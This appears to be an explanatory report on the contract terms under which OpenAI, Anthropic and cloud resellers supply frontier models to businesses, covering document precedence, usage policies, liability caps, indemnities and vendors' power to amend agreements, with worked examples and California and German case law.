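# Safety terms that companies can write into contracts with frontier AI vendors

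## The parts of a frontier model contract and what counts as a safety term

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies develop them. Businesses mostly pay by usage for access to a model that runs on the developer's or a cloud company's machines. The contract deals mainly with price, data, copyright and uptime. A safety term, by contrast, would require the vendor to take or avoid certain actions to reduce harm from its models, including harm to people who are not parties to the contract.

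A buyer can ask for a safety clause in a frontier model contract. The contract consists of several documents, and a clause put in the wrong one may have no effect.

### The documents and which one prevails

Even a buyer that has negotiated nothing accepts about five documents. The order form records what the buyer is purchasing, for how long and at what price. With OpenAI, this can be a signed paper or the web page where the buyer placed the order. The standard agreement holds the general terms on payment, confidentiality, liability and termination. Service-specific terms add rules for particular products, such as test versions or customised models. The usage policy lists what the buyer and its users may not do with the model, and a data processing addendum covers personal data. The standard agreement makes the other documents part of the contract by naming them (incorporation by reference),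 so the buyer consents to all of them at once, whether or not it has read them.

The documents that make up a contract can contradict each other, so OpenAI ranks them in section 16.2 of its Services Agreement. The order form comes first, then the service-specific terms, then the agreement itself, then OpenAI's policies. For example, if the agreement allowed OpenAI to retire a model with one month's notice but the order form required six, the buyer would get six months' notice. A negotiated safety term therefore belongs in the order form. A company might print its code of conduct for suppliers on its own purchase order, but in section 16.1 OpenAI declares any terms on a purchase order null and void.

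The ranking leaves the position of two documents unclear. OpenAI also counts the service-specific terms among its "policies", so read literally, they rank both second and last, though a sentence in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) gives them priority over the agreement. Section 16.2 does not rank the data processing addendum, although OpenAI (2025) makes it part of the agreement. A buyer whose safety term concerns data, such as how long the vendor keeps prompts to check for misuse, should specify in writing which text takes priority. The section numbers come from the May 2025 version. A newer one took effect on 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of companies' terms, reproduces lines from it on termination, liability and fees, and these match the earlier wording.

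Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* don't set a general order of precedence among the contract's documents. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* prevail for the services they cover. For example, they let Anthropic keep and review customers' data from any model it designates a "Covered Model", even if it has promised a customer zero data retention. Anthropic can update the main terms on its own, but any other change requires a written amendment signed by both parties. A buyer with a negotiated safety term would want that amendment to state that it overrides the service-specific terms, including later versions. The main terms also replace every other understanding between the parties, so a blog post or a salesperson's assurance about testing is not part of the contract.

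Neither company lists its safety framework among the documents its standard terms incorporate, so a buyer on those terms has no contractual right to hold the developer to it. The framework is the developer's published statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

### When a cloud company stands in between

A buyer may never deal with the developer's sales staff, because it can reach the model through a cloud platform it already uses, whether Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Foundry or Google's Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI). This route has practical advantages. For example, Amazon (2026) offers OpenAI's models on Bedrock at OpenAI's own prices and counts the spending toward the customer's existing spending commitment to Amazon Web Services (AWS). The seller's identity matters for a safety term, and it can differ from model to model within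 one cloud.

Anthropic sells Claude on Bedrock under its own commercial terms, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. AWS's listing for one of OpenAI's proprietary models, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra (Amazon Bedrock Edition)*, also names OpenAI as the seller. The buyer accepts the seller's licence agreement, and AWS sends the bill. AWS is the seller of the models from Meta, Mistral and Moonshot, and of the OpenAI models that anyone can download, but the developer's terms can still apply to these. For example, a Bedrock customer that uses Mistral's models accepts a cap on Mistral's liability of four months' payments or €10,000, whichever is lower. The cap does not apply to Mistral's indemnity for copyright and other intellectual property claims.

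Microsoft offers OpenAI's and Anthropic's models under different arrangements. Microsoft's *Foundry Models frequently asked questions* lists OpenAI's models among those "sold by Azure". Microsoft hosts and sells them under its own Product Terms, so the buyer's contract is with Microsoft. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that the buyer accepts a separate marketplace offer when it first deploys Claude. The charge appears on the Azure bill, but Microsoft names Anthropic as the company that runs the model, processes the data and is responsible for service levels. On Google's community forum, a reply to the user Anton231 said an older Claude model was available under Anthropic's terms of service.

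A contract binds only the companies that make it. If a company buys OpenAI's models on Azure and its contract says "the vendor will follow its safety framework", that promise comes from Microsoft, which cannot decide how OpenAI tests its models. Microsoft could perhaps agree to get the same promise from OpenAI, or to pass on what OpenAI tells it. A company's agreement with AWS does not cover anything Anthropic does.

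Some buyers still prefer to contract with the cloud company. InfoQ (2026) quotes Gregor Beuster, an engineer, who expected Anthropic's role as operator in Foundry to "ruffle some feathers in German enterprise" and found Azure's own OpenAI models much easier to get approved. That preference makes sense for data protection, but not for promises about how a developer tests and releases its models, because only the developer can keep those promises.

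Contract law partly solves this through third-party beneficiaries, who may enforce a contract without having signed it. Microsoft's terms for Grok, a model that xAI develops and Microsoft sells, let xAI enforce its acceptable use policy against the buyer. In principle, a developer could also sign a clause that lets a cloud customer enforce the developer's safety promises. Section 16.10 of OpenAI's standard agreement excludes third-party beneficiaries altogether. Even if a buyer obtained a safety term from OpenAI, a third party harmed by a model could not sue on it unless the buyer also had section 16.10 changed.

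The chain can extend one step further from the developer. Hyland's *Third Party* (2026) shows a software company passing both AWS's terms and the model developers' terms on to its own customers.

### What a safety term is made of

A buyer drafting a safety term has to choose what kind of clause to use. A promise of conduct commits the vendor to do something. For example, OpenAI promises to comply with its published security measures. In a warranty of fact, the vendor guarantees that something is true. OpenAI warrants that its services conform in all material respects to their documentation, while Anthropic warrants little beyond its authority to enter the contract. A safety warranty might state that, before releasing a model, the vendor tested whether it could help with biological weapons.

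A condition is an event on which a right or duty depends. If the event never happens, the right or duty does not arise, but nobody has broken the contract. For example, OpenAI's customers may process protected health information only if they have signed a healthcare addendum. A buyer could use a condition so that its minimum commitment (the amount it promises to spend whether or not it uses the service) extends to a new model only once the vendor has published the model's safety test results. The vendor could choose not to publish them, but the buyer would then not have to spend money on that model. A vendor that refuses to bind itself with a three-year promise might accept such a condition.

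A remedy is what the buyer gets when the vendor breaks a term, such as damages, a refund, or the right to end the contract. Damages work badly for safety terms because they generally compensate the buyer only for its own losses. If a vendor skips a test and a criminal then uses its model to attack a hospital, a buyer in another industry may have lost nothing. Even when the buyer does lose something, OpenAI and Anthropic generally limit their liability to twelve months' fees. A safety term that protects people outside the contract therefore needs another remedy, such as the right to leave or withhold payment.

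To work in practice, the term needs four parts: a duty, a trigger, proof of compliance and a consequence. A clause on incidents might read:

> If Vendor learns that a model supplied under this agreement has caused serious harm to anyone, Vendor will notify Buyer within 72 hours and, within 30 days, deliver an independent investigator's report stating when Vendor first learned of the harm. If Vendor misses either deadline, Buyer may terminate for cause and owes no further minimum commitment.

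The vendor's duty is to notify the buyer, and this duty is triggered when the vendor learns of serious harm. The vendor's report provides the proof because it gives the date of discovery, which the buyer needs to tell whether the vendor gave notice within 72 hours. The consequence is that the buyer can end the contract without paying anything more.

OpenAI already gives its customers a roughly similar clause for information security. OpenAI must comply with its security measures, and the customer may terminate if an update to them materially weakens security as a whole. Once a year, the customer may also ask for the latest report by an independent auditor. But the customer has only five business days to act, counted from the update rather than from any notice of it. Any termination also makes unpaid minimum commitments due at once, unless the customer terminates "for cause", which the agreement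 does not define. A customer that terminated over weakened security might therefore still have to pay for the rest of the term, which is why the sample clause ends as it does.

### Five demands and whom they protect

Five demands cover most of what a buyer could ask of a vendor's safety conduct.

| Demand | What the vendor would promise | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence to a safety framework | To keep to its published framework while the contract lasts | Mostly third parties, since the frameworks concern dangers such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks |
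| Incident notice | To tell the buyer, within a fixed time, when a model causes or nearly causes serious harm | The buyer, which can switch the model off; third parties too, if the duty covers incidents outside the buyer's own account |
| Outside evaluation | To let someone other than itself test the model or its safeguards | The buyer, if the tests concern the security of its data; third parties, if they concern dangerous capabilities |
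| Notice of model changes | To warn the buyer before altering, replacing or retiring a model | Mostly the buyer, whose product may stop working; third parties when the change weakens a safeguard |
| Termination rights | To let the buyer leave without penalty if the vendor fails in its safety duties | The buyer; third parties only as far as the fear of losing revenue changes what the vendor does |

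The last column matters because a clause can look like a safety term but protect only the buyer. For example, OpenAI must notify customers when an update materially reduces what its services can do, and customers may then terminate the contract. This helps a company whose software depends on a feature, but it does little for anyone worried about misuse. Loosening a safeguard would, if anything, let the model do more, so the vendor would not have to give notice under that clause.

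The most obvious reason for a company to use its bargaining power on safety terms is its own exposure. A business that builds an application on OpenAI's models must indemnify OpenAI (pay its losses) for outsiders' claims related to that application, while OpenAI's indemnity in return covers intellectual property. If the model gives dangerous advice to the business's customers, the business will probably bear the loss. A company may also need safety terms to satisfy regulators. For example, a bank may have to show its supervisor that it can inspect an important supplier and leave it in an orderly way, which requires a contract that provides for both.

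Some buyers may also feel responsible for what their payments fund. Fees for today's models help pay to train the next ones, and a company that thinks some of that work is dangerous may want a say in how the vendor does it. This is the weakest of the reasons commercially, but it is the one most likely to lead a buyer to insist that the vendor follow a safety framework when the buyer's own use of the model is harmless.

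## Usage policies: the safety duties that OpenAI and Anthropic place on buyers

OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard agreements set many safety duties, nearly all of them for the buyer. The vendor decides what buyers may do with its models, watches for violations and can cut off access. It promises very little about how it builds or tests the models.

### Who owes what to whom

Anthropic sets out most of these duties in section D of its commercial terms. In D.1, each side promises to obey the laws that apply to it. The other duties fall on the buyer. Under D.2, the buyer and its users must follow the usage policy, and the buyer must cooperate with reasonable requests for information, such as who it is and how it uses Claude. Under D.3, the buyer is responsible for judging whether Claude's answers suit its purpose and whether a person should review them, and it must warn its users that factual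 statements in them may be wrong. D.4 forbids building a competing product or reverse-engineering the service, which protects Anthropic's business more than safety. Under D.5, the buyer is responsible for everything that happens under its account and must promptly tell Anthropic if someone breaks into it.

D.1 could help a buyer somewhat. If a law on providing AI services required Anthropic to report serious incidents, failing to report one would arguably also breach its contract with every customer. But the buyer would gain no more than the law already requires, and might never learn of the breach.

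OpenAI lists its restrictions in section 3.3. The buyer may not break the law or OpenAI's policies, violate other people's rights, let minors use the service without a parent's consent, or bypass "protective measures or safety mitigations". The buyer must hold its own users to the same rules.

| Subject | What the buyer owes | What the vendor owes |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | To follow the usage policy and make its users follow it | No matching duty about how it trains or tests the model |
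| Quality of the replies | To check that they suit the purpose | OpenAI: a service that matches its documentation. Anthropic: no warranty |
| Security | To report a break-in to its account | OpenAI: to keep to its security measures. Anthropic: to protect the buyer's content with reasonable care |
| Claims by outsiders | To pay for claims over misuse and over the data it submits. OpenAI adds claims over the buyer's applications | To pay for intellectual property claims |

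The ban on bypassing safeguards also makes it harder for a buyer to check how well those safeguards work. A bank, for example, might want to test how easily someone could trick the model into helping with fraud. Anthropic forbids such tests without its prior authorisation, and OpenAI's wording seems to cover them too. A buyer that wants to run them therefore needs written permission.

### What the policies forbid

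Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, begins with bans that apply to everyone. For example, nobody may use Claude to design weapons, break into computer systems without the owner's permission, disrupt a power grid or track people without their consent. Most of these bans protect third parties, but a few, such as the ban on "sustained and needless" cruelty toward Anthropic's models, protect other interests.

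The policy also sets conditions for uses in eleven areas, including credit, hiring, housing and medicine, that Anthropic allows but considers risky to individuals. A bank that uses Claude to recommend whether to grant a loan must have the recommendation reviewed by a qualified person who has the authority to change it, and must tell the applicant that it used AI. Loan approvals need this review too, because Anthropic waives it only for certain favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim.

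Other conditions apply when Claude controls machinery that could hurt someone and no person approves each action. If a warehouse lets Claude steer a robot among its workers, a qualified person must be able to watch the robot and stop it at any time. The robot must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. The robot or a separate controller must enforce limits on speed and force, so that a mistake by Claude cannot override them.

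OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025, forbid many of the same uses, including weapons development, malicious hacking, and tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. OpenAI adds duties for particular features in its service terms, last updated on 13 November 2026. A buyer that uses OpenAI's agents is responsible for what they do and must supervise them as closely as the task requires. A buyer that switches off or ignores a relevant safety feature can lose OpenAI's indemnity for copyright claims over the model's output.

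Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI also publish rules for how customers may use their AI services, such as Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy and Amazon's Responsible AI Policy. A buyer on a cloud platform may have to follow two sets of rules, for example when buying xAI's Grok from Microsoft. The commitments vendors make in return again concern intellectual property. ConductAtlas quotes an xAI clause that makes the remedies in one section the customer's only recourse for infringement claims, and OpenAI has a similar clause.

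### How the policies changed in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has loosened its rules and then tightened them. Its 2025 *Usage policy update* limited the conditions for high-risk uses to cases where consumers see the model's output, and excluded dealings between businesses. The 2026 policy applies the conditions to anyone who uses Claude for a high-risk recommendation. Under the 2025 update, an employer that screened job applicants with Claude and showed the results only to its own managers could probably have ignored the conditions. Now it needs a qualified reviewer and has to tell the applicants.

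Anthropic relaxed other rules in the same revision, dropping its blanket ban on personalised vote targeting and taking journalism off the high-risk list, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). The ban in that title covers networks of websites that pose as independent sources to influence search engines and AI systems.

Anthropic published the new policy on 8 October 2026, which gave buyers five weeks to adapt. Both Anthropic and OpenAI can change their usage policies without the buyer's signature.

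### How vendors enforce them

Vendors enforce these rules mainly by monitoring use. Anthropic's Safeguards Team looks for violations, and automatic filters can block a reply as the model produces it. A block does not by itself mean the user broke a rule. Security researchers and biologists, whose legitimate work can resemble misuse, can apply for adjusted filters through verification programmes. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the buyer or slow, suspend or end the buyer's access.

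The commercial terms set a slightly higher bar for suspension. Under section I.3, Anthropic must "reasonably" believe that the buyer or any of its users is breaking the rules. One employee's misuse could therefore cause a whole company to lose access. Anthropic may also suspend a customer for reasons largely unrelated to safety, such as a legal problem that would materially raise the cost of serving it. It promises reasonable efforts to give notice but accepts no liability for losses from a suspension, so if it suspends a company's customer service system by mistake, the company bears the losses.

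Section 8 of OpenAI's agreement is somewhat gentler. When a single user breaks the rules, OpenAI may ask the buyer to suspend that user, and it suspends the user itself only if the buyer does not do so promptly. It can suspend the whole service if the law requires it, if the buyer violates the agreement or a policy, or if there is a "Security Emergency". In an emergency, it promises to try to keep the suspension narrow. These details come from the May 2025 text. A machine-written summary by ConductAtlas of the version in force since January 2026 describes the emergency ground as preventing harm, which may be broader.

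Neither vendor gives buyers a matching right to withhold payment while they investigate a suspected safety failure by the vendor. The vendors' powers do protect outsiders, though. OpenAI may keep a customer's abusive content after the contract ends, and may share information about it after a suspension or termination if that is necessary to protect someone from harm. It is not obliged to do either. Anthropic goes further on one subject by stating in its usage policy that it will report child sexual abuse material to the authorities when it detects it. Because the policy is part of the contract, this is arguably a safety duty that Anthropic already owes every buyer.

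The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, publicly fought Anthropic over such limits in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and in March the Department declared Claude a supply chain risk and ordered its removal within 180 days. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. On 25 September a divided appeals court upheld the Department's decision, and Anthropic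 asked the full court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged that a rehearing was likely. The dispute shows that a usage policy can be negotiable, at least for governments, although the Department wanted fewer safety limits rather than more and had powers that no private buyer has. Anthropic's current policy allows it to tailor the restrictions for some government customers but mentions no such option for companies.

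### What a buyer recovers when the vendor fails

Suppose an online retailer pays $2 million a year for a model that handles orders and refunds. The vendor releases an update without testing it properly, and the update weakens a safeguard. Criminals then trick the model into giving them access to customers' accounts. The retailer closes its shop for a month and loses $50 million in all.

| Loss | Amount | Can the retailer claim it? |
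|---|---|---|
| Repairing its systems | $6 million | Probably, as a direct loss |
| Profits lost during the closure | $30 million | Generally no |
| Compensation to its customers | $14 million | Open to dispute |
| Total | $50 million | At most $2 million after the cap |

To recover anything, the retailer must first show that the vendor broke a promise or another legal duty. This may be hard under Anthropic's terms, because Anthropic provides its services "as is" and does not promise to test them. OpenAI's warranty would give the retailer a better case if the documentation described the safeguard that failed. However, OpenAI accepts no liability if the retailer was using a test version.

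If the retailer can prove a breach, the exclusion of indirect damages may still limit what it recovers. Direct losses, such as the repair bill, follow immediately from the breach, while indirect losses follow from the buyer's own circumstances. Both vendors exclude lost profits. The retailer could argue that it should recover the compensation it paid to customers, but the vendor would probably call that indirect too.

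The argument would make no difference here, because the repairs alone exceed the cap, which is the previous twelve months' fees. The retailer gets at most $2 million, or 4% of its loss. If the failure came three months into the contract and the retailer paid monthly, the cap would be only $500,000. Anthropic's limits also apply to negligence claims, so the retailer cannot easily avoid them by suing outside the contract. The exclusion matters more when direct losses are small. If the repairs cost $300,000, the retailer would get only that amount, even though the cap would allow more.

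Neither of OpenAI's limits applies to gross negligence (an extreme lack of care) or wilful misconduct, so the retailer would try to prove that releasing the update untested was more than an ordinary mistake. It would have a stronger argument for wilful misconduct if OpenAI had promised in writing to run a particular test and knowingly skipped it. OpenAI also allows claims for indirect losses if it fails to follow its security measures, but the cap still applies. Anthropic's terms contain no exception for gross negligence, although a court might refuse to enforce the cap in an extreme case.

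### Why the buyer's indemnity has no cap

Now suppose the retailer's staff use the model to run a scam, the victims sue the vendor, and a court awards them $50 million. The retailer has to pay the full amount, because both vendors exempt indemnities from the cap.

This exemption also removes the cap on the vendor's indemnity, so a buyer that faced a $50 million copyright claim over the model's output could, with some exceptions, recover the whole sum. But the vendor's indemnity covers only intellectual property, so only the buyer, whose indemnity covers misuse, has promised to pay without limit when a model hurts people.

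The vendor has a reasonable argument for leaving the buyer's indemnity uncapped. The scam's victims never agreed to a liability cap, so they can sue the vendor for their entire loss. If the retailer's indemnity were capped at $2 million, the vendor would pay the other $48 million for conduct it had forbidden.

OpenAI's agreement requires the buyer to indemnify it against any outside claim related to the buyer's application, even if the buyer has done nothing wrong. In the first example, the retailer's customers might sue OpenAI over the weakened safeguard. Read literally, the agreement would make the retailer pay for that lawsuit, though a court might not enforce this if OpenAI was at fault. A buyer could ask OpenAI to exclude claims that result from OpenAI's own safety failures.

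Anthropic's terms already include a partial exclusion of this kind. Under section K.3, the buyer's indemnity does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic breaking the law or breaching the agreement. Poor testing does not clearly breach the standard terms. But if the buyer negotiated a promise from Anthropic to test its models in a certain way, and Anthropic broke it, the buyer could cite that breach to reduce what it owes under the indemnity.

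### The vendors' case for one-sided duties

Vendors have good reason to impose duties on buyers because they can see misuse across all their customers, while each buyer sees only its own account. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms that used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Someone who looked at only one of those accounts might have noticed nothing wrong.

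Buyers also control how they deploy a model. A bank decides whether an employee reviews a loan recommendation, and a warehouse decides where its robot may go. Anthropic cannot supervise these uses from a distance, so it makes sense for the contract to make the buyer responsible for supervising them.

This reasoning does not explain why the vendor owes so little in return. If each party should answer for what it controls, the vendor should answer for training, testing and the decision to release a model, none of which the buyer can influence. The vendor also sees a wider range of misuse than buyers do and will often learn of a dangerous flaw first, which supports a duty to warn them.

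The potential size of the losses also helps explain why vendors are reluctant to give up their liability caps. One faulty model could harm thousands of customers at once, and a vendor that owed each of them full compensation might not survive. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that the prospectus also describes uncertainty about how far contracts would protect the company if its agents caused harm.

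But a vendor could keep its cap on damages and still accept safety duties. For instance, it could promise to report serious incidents and let the buyer end the contract without penalty if it didn't. That would cost the vendor far less than unlimited damages. OpenAI already accepts a similar arrangement for information security.

A vendor could fairly object to a clause that fixes the testing method, because methods change quickly and it cannot promise thousands of customers to keep using a particular test. But a duty to disclose the results would leave the vendor free to improve its tests. The most likely explanation for the missing duties is that the vendors wrote the standard agreements and most buyers have cared more about data and copyright. Anthropic apparently thinks that could change. It warned investors in the prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon might lead customers to demand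 extra contractual protections.

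## How OpenAI and Anthropic can change their agreements after signature

OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard agreements both let the vendor change the contract without the buyer's signature, so a buyer that negotiates a safety term also has to stop the vendor from rewriting it. OpenAI exempts customers with a signed order form from such changes, but the exemption doesn't cover services it launches later. Anthropic's published terms contain no such exemption.

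### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Under section M.3, Anthropic may update its commercial terms at any time. An update binds customers 30 days after Anthropic posts it or they otherwise receive notice, whether or not they have read it. Updates that respond to a change in the law take effect immediately. No update applies retroactively, so Anthropic presumably couldn't lower its liability cap for a loss that a customer has already suffered.

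The clause covers "these Terms", which under section M.9 include the usage policy, the service-specific terms and the price list. The 30-day period therefore probably applies to those documents too. Anthropic gave five weeks' notice of its 2026 usage policy, which fits this reading.

Because posting is enough, a customer can miss an update. Anthropic states in its *Trust & Compliance Center* that it will email customers when it updates these documents. But that statement is not part of the contract, so an update would probably still bind a customer that never got the email.

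A customer that dislikes an update can end the agreement at any time, without giving a reason. M.3 therefore poses little risk to a company that pays only for what it uses and could switch to another model within a month. The clause is riskier for a company that has prepaid or signed a minimum commitment, because the commercial terms don't entitle a customer that leaves to a refund.

### OpenAI's test of what is material

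Under section 16.13 of the May 2025 text, OpenAI gives at least 30 days' notice of an update if it decides "in its sole judgment" that the update materially affects the customer's rights or obligations. If the law requires the change, OpenAI gives as much notice as is reasonably possible. Any other update takes effect on the day OpenAI posts it. A customer that keeps using the service accepts the update.

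Suppose a bank uses an OpenAI model to answer its customers' questions, and OpenAI posts a change to its terms that it considers minor. If the bank is still using the model later that day, it has accepted the new terms, even though its lawyers haven't read them yet.

A customer that objects to an update may stop using the services, but it still owes any minimum commitment. It may also terminate "under Section 11", which allows termination only if the other party becomes insolvent, closes down, or commits a material breach and fails to fix it within 30 days. Posting an update that the contract permits is not a breach.

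### The exception for signed order forms

An OpenAI update does not apply to an order form that both sides signed before OpenAI gave notice of it, unless the law requires the change. A company that signs a three-year order form in January 2027 could keep most of its terms until 2030. Orders placed through an automated web page do not have this protection, so a company has good reason to ask for a signed order form even when it could buy through the website.

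The exception does not cover updates that relate to a service or feature OpenAI launched after the signature. Such an update applies as soon as the customer first uses that service. Suppose that in June 2027 OpenAI posts an update that halves the liability cap and lets OpenAI keep for two years all prompts sent to a new model. In July the customer starts using the new model.

| Part of the update | Older models | New model |
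|---|---|---|
| Two years' storage of prompts | Does not apply | Applies from first use |
| Lower liability cap | Does not apply | Unclear, because a cap on all claims arguably relates to the new model too |

The agreement does not say whether a new model counts as a new "Service or feature", but OpenAI would have a strong argument that it does.

OpenAI's definition of its policies leaves a wider gap. The policies normally stay as they were when the customer last signed an order form or renewed. But if the customer uses a new service OpenAI has since added to its service-specific terms, "the OpenAI Policies in effect as of that Customer use will apply". Read literally, this means that trying one new product could apply the latest usage policy to everything the customer buys. Signing a second order form, perhaps for 50 extra licences, could do the same.

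Renewal also brings in the latest policies, but a customer that doesn't want to renew must refuse at least 30 days before the new term starts. If OpenAI posts a policy change 20 days before the new term starts and considers it minor, the change will be in force at renewal, and it will be too late for the customer to refuse.

The exception therefore does little for a buyer that wants each new model. It mainly preserves the old terms for models the buyer will soon stop using, while each new model can bring new terms, as happened with Anthropic's data retention rule for Claude Fable 5. A buyer that stays on an old model keeps the old terms only until the vendor retires that model. This is a serious weakness for safety terms, because a buyer worried about dangerous capabilities will usually care most about the newest model.

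### Why a signature protects less with Anthropic

Section M.3 makes no exception for signed orders. Section H.1 lets the parties agree on their own prices, but no similar provision protects other terms. A buyer can still add protection through an amendment that both sides sign.

The amendment should override later versions of both the main terms and the service-specific terms. Otherwise, Anthropic could argue that a new version had replaced the amendment, because the terms replace every other understanding between the parties. The buyer would answer that a signed amendment is part of the terms.

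Updates can also apply to companies that have no direct relationship with Anthropic. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software contracts that bind the supplier's customers to the "most current version" of Anthropic's commercial terms. Those customers would have to check Anthropic's website for changes as well as their supplier's.

### What has changed since 2023

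Archived versions show that both vendors have used their power to amend, sometimes in the buyer's favour.

| Version | Change | Whom it helped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 14 November 2023 | Signed order forms stopped protecting buyers from updates about services launched later | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, 14 November 2023 | The intellectual property indemnity expressly covered training data | Buyers |
| Anthropic, 1 May 2024 | Anthropic could name a customer publicly without its permission | Anthropic |
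| OpenAI, by 31 May 2025 | Customers without a fixed term lost their express right to leave at any time | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, by 31 May 2025 | A list of security duties moved from the contract to a separate document | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, current terms | The duty to report breaches of confidentiality was gone | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, current terms | Customers could opt out of publicity | Buyers |

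The exception for signed order forms was once much stronger. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) of 28 August did not limit it for new services. OpenAI added that limit in its *Business terms* (2023) of 14 November. That version also excluded orders made through automated pages, and widened both the power to amend and the exception to cover OpenAI's policies.

The November version let a customer without a fixed term leave at any time by deleting its account, so such a customer could act on the instruction to terminate if it disliked an update. *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, records that a new agreement replaced those terms on 31 May 2025. The new agreement keeps the instruction but no longer includes the right to leave by deleting the account.

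The same agreement changed OpenAI's security duties. In 2023 the contract itself required OpenAI to use multi-factor authentication for employees, keep logs and review its security periodically. The new agreement requires OpenAI to follow a separate document, which OpenAI may update. Buyers should watch for the same change in safety terms. A promise to "follow our testing policy" is weaker than a promise to run tests described in the contract, because the vendor can rewrite the policy.

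Anthropic's most relevant change was to remove its duty to notify customers of incidents. In January 2024, Anthropic promised to tell a customer promptly if it knew or suspected a breach of the customer's confidential information, and to help limit the damage. The May 2024 version kept this duty, but it is missing from the current terms, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* dates to 17 June 2025. Data protection law still requires notice of some breaches of personal data, but it wouldn't cover a leak of a buyer's plans for a new product, for example.

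The incorporated documents can change more often than the main agreement. ConductAtlas found that in October OpenAI's agreement was still dated 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms* lists changes to the service terms on 2 June, 13 June and 11 September, and OpenAI updated them again on 13 November. Most of the listed changes concern particular products, but a buyer that checks only the main agreement will miss them.

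The date on an agreement does not reliably show whether its text has changed. ConductAtlas (2026) detected five altered sentences in OpenAI's main agreement on 13 June, although the date stayed the same. These changes may have been trivial, like the formatting changes it found in May, but a buyer should still save its own copy of every document on the day it signs.

### How far courts enforce these clauses

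Both vendors choose California law for customers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. California courts generally enforce a party's power to amend a contract, but only within limits, because an unlimited power would make that party's promises illusory, meaning it would be free not to keep them.

The California Supreme Court set out the main limits in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000). Pacific Bell had promised to find other jobs for managers whose positions it eliminated, as long as its business conditions did not materially change. It ended the policy in 1992, and 60 former managers sued. The court held, by four votes to three, that the company could end a policy of indefinite length after a reasonable time, with reasonable notice and without taking away benefits employees had already earned. It also noted that an unqualified right to modify or terminate a contract is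 not enforceable.

*Badie v. Bank of America* (1998) concerned what a company can change. The bank's contracts let it change their terms, and in 1992 it told customers, in a notice enclosed with their bills, that disputes would go to arbitration. A California appeal court refused to enforce the change. The original contracts did not cover how to resolve disputes, and the court held that good faith prevented the bank from adding an entirely new subject that customers could not have expected.

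In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), a telephone company posted new terms on its website, and a customer who said he was never notified kept using the service. A federal appeals court held that he had not agreed to the new terms, because customers have no duty to keep checking a website for changes.

These cases protected individuals, and courts would probably be less sympathetic to a business. In *Carma Developers v. Marathon Development* (1992), a commercial lease let the landlord end it if the tenant asked to sublet. The landlord did so to take the profit from higher rents. The California Supreme Court allowed it because the duty of good faith could not forbid what the contract expressly permitted.

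An arbitrator would probably uphold an ordinary update under either vendor's clause. Both clauses give some notice and limit retroactive changes to some degree, and a business that agreed to notice by posting would have trouble relying on *Douglas*. A buyer would have a better case if the vendor used an update to delete a negotiated safety promise, because the buyer could argue that a power to do so would make the promise illusory. But the result would be hard to predict, partly because both vendors send most disputes to private arbitration, and courts can rarely correct an arbitrator's legal errors.

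German law is stricter. Section 307 of the German Civil Code invalidates standard terms that unreasonably disadvantage the other party, and section 310 extends this test to contracts between businesses. A clause that let a supplier change almost anything without a good reason would be at serious risk of being invalid. But a company in Munich that accepts either vendor's standard agreement also accepts Irish law. European rules generally let businesses make that choice, and the EU's directive on unfair terms protects only consumers. To benefit from the German test, the company would probably have to negotiate for German law.

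### Do business buyers get better standard terms?

Research on software contracts suggests that businesses do not automatically get better standard terms than consumers. *What's in a Standard Form Contract?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2007) compared 647 software licences with the default rules of American sales law, which apply when a contract does not address an issue. Almost all the licences favoured the seller more than the default rules did. Licences for business products had much the same terms as those for consumer products.

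Competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might not be enough to improve their standard agreements either. In *Competition and the Quality of Standard Form Contracts* (2008), Marotta-Wurgler used the same 647 licences and found that companies with large and small market shares offered similar terms.

One likely reason is that very few buyers read the terms. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence. A corporate legal department is more likely to read a contract before signing it, but it may not reread the terms on the vendor's website every month.

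*Set in Stone?* (Marotta-Wurgler and Taylor, 2013) followed 264 consumer software licences from 2003 to 2010. About 40% changed materially, and on average the changes favoured sellers. The licences covered mass-market products, so these figures don't show what a large customer gets by negotiating.

*Negotiating Cloud Contracts* (2012), by Hon, Millard and Walden, draws on interviews about cloud computing with people at more than 20 organisations. The provider's power to change its service unilaterally was among the six issues that customers negotiated most, along with liability and the right to leave. Large customers had more success than small ones. This suggests that a big buyer of AI models can reasonably ask for a limit on amendments, while a small one may have to rely on its freedom to leave.

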